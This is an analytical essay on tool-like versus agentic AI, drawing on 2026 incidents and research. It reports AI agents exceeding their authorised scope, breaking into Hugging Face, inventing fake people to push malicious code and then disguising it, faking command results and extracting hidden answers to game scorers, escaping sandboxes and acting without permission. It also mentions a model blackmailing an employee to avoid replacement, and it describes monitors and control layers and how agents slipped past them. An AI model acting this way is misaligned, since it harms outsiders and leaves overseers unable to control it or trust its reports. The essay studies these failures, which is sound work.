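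Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as intelligent as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, and then it performs as well as the tool. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, which takes data. It also addresses only performance, while people who prefer tools worry about an agent's ability to act.

He admits that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train, and he calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Language models are evidence for this last point, since they acquire most of their knowledge by predicting existing text. But he points out that GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text, so a tool trained this way may already have much of what an agent needs.

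The technical argument uses "action" too broadly. It counts choosing the next training photograph as an action, though that choice gives a program no power over the world. In the chemist's case, a computer can choose each dose while a technician runs the test, and the number of tests still falls from 1,000 to ten. The technician slows the work, but that delay supports the economic argument rather than the technical one. The technical argument is strongest when learning takes a huge number of trials and no simulation is good enough to replace them. AlphaGo could play its games inside a computer, but a robot that has to handle unfamiliar objects may need practice in the real world.

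### How small the step is

Between 2023 and 2026, developers moved toward agents, as Gwern had predicted. Shavit and colleagues wrote that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) dates OpenAI's first agent, Operator, to January 2025. Operator typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser. Codex, which carries out multi-step programming tasks, followed in May. By July 2026, OpenAI was describing an internal model designed to work unsupervised for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes that model, also discusses agents whose work may last hours, days or even weeks.

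Launch dates show what companies expected to sell, but they are weaker evidence of how much control users want to give up. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives some evidence on that in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference. He says language models have been so influential in his field because of coding agents. People first tried "vibe coding", describing what they wanted and leaving the code to the model. They learned that this was not the best way to develop production software and now have more sophisticated ways of working with agents. Users evidently want agents, but they don't simply want to be less involved when the results matter.

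Turning a tool into an agent takes surprisingly little code. A simple scaffold is enough, as in Veedrac's paperclip story. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and this loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished.

A planner might even recommend that people turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool that has to find the best plan using its owner's resources. The tool is itself one of those resources, perhaps the most effective one, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to make this change without being advised to, because he thinks competition will lead them to remove the human from the loop once the human contributes nothing.

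However, running a model in a loop doesn't make it a competent agent. If a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will complete a 20-step task only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, the figure is 82 per cent. Long tasks therefore require better models. Developers train models for these tasks because users want agents and it makes business sense, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

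Supporters of tools can best answer the claim that the drift toward agents is inevitable by pointing out that only a few companies can afford to train a leading model to stay competent through a long task. A limit on that training would therefore apply to a small number of organisations. It would have to come before the training, because anyone with access to the finished model could easily add the loop that makes it an agent.

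### What an agent must know about the world

The predictor view assumes that a system can have knowledge of the world without pursuing goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have such knowledge, in the form of a learned *world model* that predicts what each action will lead to.

Their setting is an environment with a finite number of states, in which P is the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. A goal can consist of up to n sub-goals in order, and n is its *depth*. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to that depth, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. An observer can then work out an estimate P̂ of each probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

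|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a button sometimes opens a door. An observer tells the agent to get either at most 50 openings or more than 50 from 100 presses, and to show by its first action which it will attempt. A competent agent chooses the likelier one. The observer then repeats the test with thresholds of 60, 70 and so on. If the agent switches from "more than" to "at most" at about 70, the observer can infer, without looking inside the agent, that the button opens the door about 70 per cent of the time.

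For an event with a true probability of 50 per cent and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points at a depth of 101 and 0.7 points at 10,001. Agents that can reach more distant goals must therefore contain more accurate models. At a depth of 1 the formula sets no limit on the error, and Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that optimises only for the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model at all. This result supports Drexler's case, since a service with a very short task may be useful without modelling much of the wider world.

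Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The original proof covers only fully observable environments. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends it to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents.

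The theorem proves that a capable agent contains a predictor, but it doesn't prove the converse. A weather model, for example, can be very accurate without preferring one kind of weather to another. To turn a world model into an agent, someone must add a goal, a way of searching for actions that reach it, and a way of carrying them out. Richens and colleagues point out that, in principle, an accurate model is enough to work out good actions for any well-defined goal, with no further experience of the world. Bengio's plan for an agent relies on this.

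In practice the search can be the hard part, as it was for Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube. The model may also need to suit the task. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model has to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose, so a predictor that explains data well could still lack the details a robot needs to pick up a cup. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how hard it is to turn a predictor into an agent, which depends on the task.

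This partly supports those who prefer tools, because a world model can be built without building an agent and could then be used to check an agent's plans. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from the agent for the same purpose. But an extracted model that is accurate about everyday events could still miss the rare disasters for which people want a check. If a disaster has a true probability of 0.1 per cent, the formula for n = 101 and δ = 0.1 allows an estimate anywhere between zero and nearly 0.6 per cent.

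### Training general agents to stay within limits

OpenAI still favors building general agents, arguing that people can learn to control them by using them in stages. The company used to picture artificial general intelligence as a single moment of transformation, but *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the first such system as one point in a series of increasingly useful ones. If each system resembles the last, experience with one should help people control the next.

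The internal model of 2026 shows how this is meant to work. OpenAI gave a limited number of employees access and monitored the results. In ways that earlier tests had not revealed, the model sometimes exceeded its *authorised scope*, the actions and targets that the people in charge had allowed for a task. OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that the model retained its instructions less well as a task went on, and trained it to retain them. It also built a monitor that follows the whole task, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

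OpenAI then replayed a few of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. A replay doesn't reproduce the original events exactly, and OpenAI judged the severity itself. Still, the method addresses the main weakness of the softbot's list of prohibitions, because it lets OpenAI learn from cases that nobody thought of.

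It also offers a way around the slowest step. OpenAI estimates that its wider monitoring system adds 20 per cent to the computing power used by the models it watches, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If it added 20 per cent to the running time instead, the half-minute task in the earlier table would take six seconds longer, whereas the person adds ten minutes. People step in only when the system raises an alarm, and OpenAI's staff are then expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

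The other safeguards are meant to compensate for one another's failures. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes four layers of protection and three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A safety review comes before each move to the next stage. During training, when OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, it relies more on monitoring and on *sandboxes*, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. The company now considers it responsible to train its leading models without live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to break out of sandboxes so that engineers can find the gaps. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own training to respect limits. The company adopted much of this after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July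 2026.

The most demanding proposal applies to training itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any developer continues a leading reinforcement-learning run. A *safety case*, as used by regulators of aircraft and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The paper describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

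*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes the technical guidelines. Under them, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, penalise models that exploit their tests, and keep records that an agent can't alter. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning. Otherwise the model could earn more reward by leaving signs of misbehaviour out of that reasoning, and the people monitoring it would lose a useful warning.

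The guidelines also include checks against a company's temptation to approve its own work. According to Bu Shuqing's 2026 report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team must write a dissenting report on weaknesses in the safety case. Any senior leader who reviews it can veto the run. If nobody responds to a serious alarm in time, training stops automatically. OpenAI says it is still putting these recommendations into practice. They cover only reinforcement learning, so a separate process has to govern how people use the finished model.

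Supporters of narrow tools can use the safety case to argue for their side. A protein-structure model needs only a fairly short safety case, since the model can only output a structure. A general agent needs one that covers every kind of action it might take with a computer, and OpenAI concedes that nobody can yet make such a case as rigorous as those for aircraft. If regulators demanded that level of rigour, narrow tools would pass long before general agents did. OpenAI's present approach requires less rigour and allows work on the general system to continue while the evidence is incomplete.

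Developers can also learn from failures only if the failures are small enough to survive and visible enough to notice. The internal model's failures met both conditions, but an agent whose first serious failure was irreversible would not give developers that chance. Newer versions also don't necessarily respect limits better than older ones. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead without asking permission. The decision shows that the company's checks can stop a product, but also that developers cannot yet reliably train a model to stay within scope and then maintain that behavior.

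### Control from the institutions around the model

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put less weight on the model's own behaviour. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should control, and say that this doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. "Normal" here includes technologies as important as electricity. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control even when AI is far more advanced, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling it.

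Their reasoning depends on the difference between what a model can do and how society uses it. Someone has to turn a new capability into a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to change how they work. When electricity reached factories, owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and gained little. Narayanan says it took 40 years to learn to bring power to wherever workers needed it and to reorganise the factory around the assembly line. He expects the equivalent change for AI to take decades and says it has barely begun even in software engineering. That leaves time for companies, courts and regulators to adjust.

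If this is right, the economic pressure Gwern describes is weaker than it looks. A company that keeps people in charge of important decisions won't necessarily lose to a rival that removes them this year, because the rival still has to reorganise the rest of its work around the faster decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

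When Narayanan restated the view in his 2026 keynote, he said explicitly that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but says he isn't very worried about it. OpenAI's staged releases depend on a similar condition, because experience with one system is a poor guide to the next if the two are radically different.

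The view is more convincing about jobs than about accidents. Slow adoption limits how many companies hand their work to agents, but not what a single agent can do inside the company developing it. OpenAI's long-running model exceeded its limits during restricted internal use, before any customer had it. OpenAI found that the model often kept trying when it met a restriction, unlike an electric motor, which doesn't look for another way to run when someone cuts the power.

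People who prefer tools can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions should provide much of the control, but they use the word "tool" more narrowly. Narayanan and Kapoor think an agent can count as a tool if an organisation supervises it well, whereas Karnofsky reserves the word for systems that leave the action to a person. Those who agree with Karnofsky can argue that if society really has decades to adapt, it can keep leaving the action to people in the riskiest work until institutions have shown that they can supervise more autonomous systems.

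## What agents have done when free to choose their means

If Yudkowsky is right, a capable system with a hard goal and a wide choice of means will often find harmful ways to reach it. In 2026, developers and testers published enough about their agents' behaviour to check this prediction against real cases. Most of the evidence comes from tests of hacking ability, in which testers switch off some of a model's safeguards and ask it to break into something. Harmful options are unusually easy to reach in such tests, but the results still show what agents do when the permitted route fails. OpenAI also found similar behaviour in some ordinary tasks.

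### An exercise with open internet access

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, ran a hacking exercise on seven of them. OpenAI (2026) writes that each agent had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a final piece of data, known as a flag. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, but set no rules for using it. It also switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, filters that block dangerous hacking activity.

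AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned actions on the real internet, 19 in all.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In its one run, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login credential that another company's agent had left in public. It also put attack code on the internet, but the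 code did not work.

One agent also left public notes offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The runs are therefore not independent, so 21 per cent is an unreliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this in a fresh test.

AISI gives several explanations that don't involve a wish to do harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI hadn't been sure that models with safety training needed to be told. AISI is also unsure whether the agent understood that the maintainer was a real person and not a character in the exercise. Some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompts don't explain every case.

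A later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, behaved similarly in simulations. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, describes independent evaluations in which Astra attempted supply-chain attacks, which try to reach victims through software they depend on. Astra also created fake identities, and it sometimes asked for permission and carried on without receiving it. One possible innocent explanation is that Astra recognised it was in a simulation.

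### The breach of Hugging Face

The largest incident began with office work. In May 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, the company gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible, but the spreadsheet linked to online files that the agent couldn't open because it had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to get online by breaking through a shared service for installing software. It failed, but other agents with missing files began leaving notes for one another on the same service, and by the end of the month some had used it to reach the internet.

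In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. Under the instructions, any other method would count as a failure. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared service, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers and left out the standing instructions and automatic reviews that it uses in its products.

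The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, in which agents ran code on parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

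The agents seem to have been trying mainly to fool the scoring program. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore looked for ways to make cheating look legitimate, and hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face. OpenAI was not running that check, so they could have passed by just submitting the flag.

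METR examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour and classified 97 as interested in the scorer. This was the main motive for about 60 of them, while about 30 mainly sought solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Two-thirds had a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, both of which are instrumental goals. The counts are rough because the investigators had six days and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read and classify most of the material.

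The agents were trying to complete their tasks, but METR found that they often recognised the attack as out of scope. Before METR's investigation, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it would amount to manipulating a person. Such restraint was rare. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

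### Impossible tasks and learned habits

Many of the ExploitGym tasks may have been impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, or 22 per cent. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that had more room to reason were also more likely to join the board. Both findings fit the claim that agents searching persistently for a way to reach a hard goal are more likely to turn to options nobody intended.

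However, OpenAI reviewed the internal model's training and found that the model had earned rewards for going out of bounds, so the agents did not arrive at these options by search alone. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice website so that it showed a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took administrator control of its computer, changed the time and received a positive reward. Such probing became more common as training went on. The breach is therefore stronger evidence about outcome-based training on flawed tasks than about strong search in general. But OpenAI says that at the scale of its training, it can't easily ensure that every task has an intended solution.

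The agents' generosity also suggests that they were acting from habit. METR describes agents that ended their own runs early or risked breaking their own targets to gather information for the others. A planner that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this. OpenAI suspects that the agents were generalising from training with an official tool for working together. Yudkowsky's argument predicts the pursuit of access and credentials fairly well, but not self-sacrifice for other agents with different tasks.

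### When the test itself is wrong

Some incidents are almost entirely the testers' fault. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, told agents that they had no internet access and asked them to find hidden information in a simulated environment. A configuration error gave them access, and one fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. The model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. According to OpenAI, the model attacked the target it had been given but had been misinformed about where that target was.

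OpenAI adds that Irregular reported related incidents involving other companies in the same testing environment. A configuration error explains how a model could reach a real system, but it doesn't settle whether the model should have noticed that something was wrong.

Misconfiguration can't explain all the evidence. The Decoder, citing METR, reports that Anthropic has disclosed cases in which agents escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, which is different from being connected to the internet by mistake. It also reports that METR documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies.

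### How much measured ability rests on cheating

Agents can also use unintended means without harming any outsider. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same simple scaffold. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies as cheating. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

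The result depends heavily on how evaluators score these attempts. The middle column below uses an invented example of ten tasks, in which a model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the invented example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 3 of 10, or 30% | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
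| Left out | 3 of 6, or 50% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Counts as success | 7 of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR regards none of them as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The lowest estimate may understate what the model can do without cheating, since it might have been able to solve properly some of the tasks it cheated on. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how much a model cheats.

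Comparing a restricted agent with an unrestricted one can exaggerate how much usefulness the restrictions remove, unless somebody checks how each agent got its score. Suppose a developer trains the model to stop cheating, and its measured time horizon falls from 270 hours towards 11. Most of this apparent alignment tax would be the loss of results that nobody wanted.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

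Archer and Suhendra (2026) interpret the incidents differently in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay in Noema magazine. They think the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself, because it combines extremely general intelligence with an inability to see when carrying out an instruction literally has become absurd. A chess program doesn't need to evaluate whether a game is worth winning, because its world is closed and its goal is fixed. People meet surprises, and when their plans keep failing, they can reconsider whether the plans make sense. Archer and Suhendra consider this ability part of general intelligence.

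In Archer and Suhendra's view, language models are "plot extenders", which continue a course of events from what came before but can't experience it as having gone wrong. They think giving a model tools or a body doesn't by itself change this. On their account, the breach of Hugging Face and the case of an Anthropic model that blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced both show the limits of AI's generality. They don't conclude that the systems are safe.

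The agent that continued because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking fits this description well, since it stated the problem and then carried on with the plot. A person in its position might have told the organisers that the task was broken. But some agents did stop or object, so a model can at least produce the right question and sometimes act on the answer. Reflection gives an agent the chance to reject a bad plan but doesn't guarantee that it will, as people who can fully reflect on their plans also cheat and break into computers.

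The disagreement is partly about what "generality" means. If it means only breadth, these agents are fairly general, and their failure to question a plan is a problem of control. If it also includes the ability to question a plan, they are less general than they look. The essay also implies a hopeful prediction, that a more general system would overstep less, while Yudkowsky would expect a stronger system to find more ways to overstep.

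### Whether more capable models overstep more often

The evidence so far doesn't settle which prediction is right. GPT-6 Astra is far better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Socket argues that the simulated attacks undercut OpenAI's portrayal of Astra as much better behaved. But OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that, in realistic browsing and workplace tests, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls. These are OpenAI's own tests, but the results don't contradict the simulated attacks, because a model can behave better in workplace tasks and still overstep in a difficult hacking exercise with its classifiers off. Astra's attempted attacks also don't show, by themselves, that it oversteps more often than Sol.

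A more capable agent can clearly do more once it oversteps. An older model with the same inclinations as the ExploitGym agents would probably not have gotten into Hugging Face. The effect of capability on the inclination to overstep seems to depend on training, which can strengthen or weaken that inclination. A falling rate of misbehavior could also be misleading. METR took some comfort that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, and it warned that a future model with a cleaner record might only have learned to avoid detection.

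### Whether explicit prohibitions help

AISI's agents had a list of forbidden systems, but the maintainer of an open-source project was not on it. This is the softbot's problem on the scale of the internet, and better instructions might have helped. The ExploitGym agents did have a clear rule to use only the specified flaw, but they treated it largely as a fact about how they would be scored. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR reviewed, agents faked command results as part of an effort to hide rule-breaking from the scorer. The fakes that METR found were small trials, and the agents seldom tried to deceive people. Still, because the only penalty for breaking the rule was a lower score, the agents had a reason to hide their methods as well as a reason to obey.

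In later experiments, OpenAI tested how often models would compromise out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym. It first used the brief instructions it uses for research models, then the scaffold and instructions from its coding product, which tell the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary results, the second setup could reduce the rate to less than 1 per cent of its original level. Because the scaffold and the instructions changed together, the experiments don't show how much of the reduction came from telling the model to stay within bounds.

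A prohibition that works 99 times in 100 is very useful for a single assistant, but it may not be enough when many agents share their discoveries, because one failure can spread to the whole group. At that rate, seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would ignore it. METR traces the two decisive steps of the break-in to just two agents, whose results others then used.

### Whether fewer means would have prevented the harm

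A protein-structure model could not have caused any of these incidents. A chatbot without software tools could have suggested an attack, but a person would have had to carry it out. Despite their hacking ability, AISI's agents could not have contacted the maintainer if their connection had only let them download approved tools. AISI is now building finer controls of this kind into its exercises.

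The Hugging Face case is more complicated because OpenAI thought it had already limited its agents' means. The agents had no direct internet access, and they exploited a service meant to let them install software without it. A restriction therefore has to hold against the agent's ability to find gaps in it, and people have to respond when it fails. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late June, for example, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

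Restricting an agent's means is also less effective against cheating than against harm to outsiders. GPT-5.6 Sol needed only the test environment to extract the hidden source code in METR's test. An agent confined to a single folder can still tamper with the tests in that folder to make a program appear to work. This might mislead the agent's owner, but it would not damage another company's servers.

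## What narrow systems can do and whether they can be kept narrow

A protein-structure model could not have broken into Hugging Face, or filled in the spreadsheet that started the incident. How much people give up by using only narrow systems depends on the work they want done, and it changes over time. At one well-known mathematics contest, a general model overtook the specialised ones within a year.

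### Three years of one contest

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for people under 20, with six problems worth 42 points in total. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) and Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) give the results of AI systems for three consecutive years.

| Year | System | Result | Conditions and grading |
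|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which Google designed for mathematics | 4 of 6 problems, silver-medal standard | Took two to three days |
| 2025 | An experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI | 35 of 42 points, gold-medal standard | OpenAI's own test under contest rules; three former IMO winners graded it |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 of 42 | The IMO's organisers graded them |
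| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math | 42 of 42 | An investor's own test; AI agents graded it |

OpenAI's 2025 olympiad result is the most informative about generality. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*, OpenAI said it had not trained the model specifically for the olympiad. The model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions with no internet, code or mathematical software, whereas AlphaProof combines a neural network with symbolic tools. OpenAI disclosed neither the cost nor the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much mathematics the "general-purpose" model was trained on.

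The perfect scores of 2026, which only seven of the 666 human contestants matched, also need careful interpretation. The two Chinese systems were officially graded, but that doesn't establish that they are general, because a company can give a language model a great deal of extra training in competition problems. Some of the other four scores came from plainly general models, but the graders there were agents based on Anthropic's Claude. The contest does support the view that specialisation gave Google about a year's lead, after which a company could score higher with a model meant for many other jobs.

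AlphaFold became the leading protein-structure model without training on unrelated subjects such as law or history. Its inputs and outputs have a fixed form, and it could learn from the many structures biologists had already measured. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) mentions driving as another task that doesn't require training on a broad collection of text. It also opens by claiming that the most competent system in any particular domain is now a general one. The claim is too sweeping, given AlphaFold, but it fits mathematics and programming, where a problem may draw on almost anything the model has learned.

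### A fixed pipeline against free agents

Software repair allows a different comparison, between systems that all use a general language model and differ only in autonomy. *Agentless* (2024) asked whether programmers needed autonomous agents. In its pipeline, the model locates the fault in the code, writes possible repairs, and tests them to choose one. These steps run in a fixed order, so the model never decides what to do next. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) still counts this system as an AI software engineer, though one with no autonomy.

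On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, the pipeline fixed 96 (32 per cent) at a cost of $0.70 per problem, or about $2.20 per successful repair. No open-source agent at the time scored higher, and OpenAI adopted the pipeline to show what its models could do with real code.

This result dates from 2024. *Agentless* cited the models' limited abilities as one reason to doubt agents. That was a good reason, because an unreliable model has fewer chances to go wrong if it makes fewer decisions. Models have since become much more reliable, and developers now sell agents that work for hours. Some jobs are also poorly suited to a fixed sequence, however good the model is. If one step depends on what the previous step finds, nobody can write the sequence in advance, as Soares argued about laboratory science.

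Agents that choose their own steps create engineering problems that success rates don't measure. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes Claude Research, in which a lead agent assigns searches to several others and combines their findings. When answers were poor, its developers needed records of the whole run to work out which part to change. With a three-step pipeline, a developer can read the three outputs and see which one was wrong. Software updates to Claude Research could also arrive while agents were still working.

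The same survey cites a guide that recommends developers first try a single call to a language model, with some retrieved documents and examples, and check whether that is adequate. So the less autonomous design is still a sensible place to start in late 2026. It does nearly as well as a more autonomous one on a well-defined repair, but much worse on an open-ended investigation.

### Letting a proof checker decide

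In mathematics, unlike most other work, a computer can check every step of an argument if people write the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. This leaves people with less to inspect themselves.

When good candidates are rare, an inspector who misses even 1 per cent of the bad ones can end up approving mostly bad ones, as with Wentworth's list of plans. A proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof avoids this problem, however rare correct proofs are. Broad, strong search is acceptable here because wrong proofs fail the check, so even ten times as many would only use more computing time.

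The checker has to withstand a search that may find loopholes in it. Lean's `sorry` keyword stands in for a missing piece of proof, and users can add new axioms, so a serious check has to forbid both. Epoch AI checks the problem set in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* with Comparator, which Lean's developers designed to resist deliberate attempts to cheat.

Someone also has to translate the problem into Lean correctly. Of Epoch AI's 68 problems, 50 already had a Lean version from a Google project. Epoch AI had an AI system write the other 18 and warns that these may contain errors. A system could produce a flawless but useless proof of a mistranslated problem, much as the softbot could satisfy its tape rule by emptying a file. Lean also checks only the finished proof, so it would accept a valid proof even if an agent had broken into a university's computers to find the missing idea.

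### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's 2026 releases show how much depends on whether the checker has run. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Its unreleased model Astra had written a Lean version of all ten arguments, according to an OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, many of them without a Lean version.

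The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced claimed solutions to roughly 9 per cent of them, at an average of about three hours of computing with OpenAI's public models. Sources differ on how many results have been checked. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a figure from OpenAI's repository of about 42 per cent of the main results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts by problem and finds Lean code for 127 of the 372, or 34 per cent. On either count, more than half depend on a written argument that only people or other models can judge.

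The first serious errors led OpenAI to withdraw three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them. The cause was a wrong sign, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others had borrowed from it. Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that all three came from a group without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

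Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate. Mowshowitz infers that the model must check its own work fairly well, since many mathematicians would be eager to find a mistake. But the figure comes from the first days, and many of the papers are more than 100 pages long. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is worried about the proofs that haven't been checked in Lean.

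Human review is slow even for a single result. On October 26 OpenAI claimed to have settled part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it. They want to be convinced it is correct before anyone else sees it.

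### A checked theorem with an unchecked explanation

A Lean check can pass even when the written proof beside it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which claims that p(x) equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the real polynomial is 1 and the false version is −1, so the two can't be equal. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. The model found the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted it because the theorem is true, but the proof it accepted was not the one the user had written.

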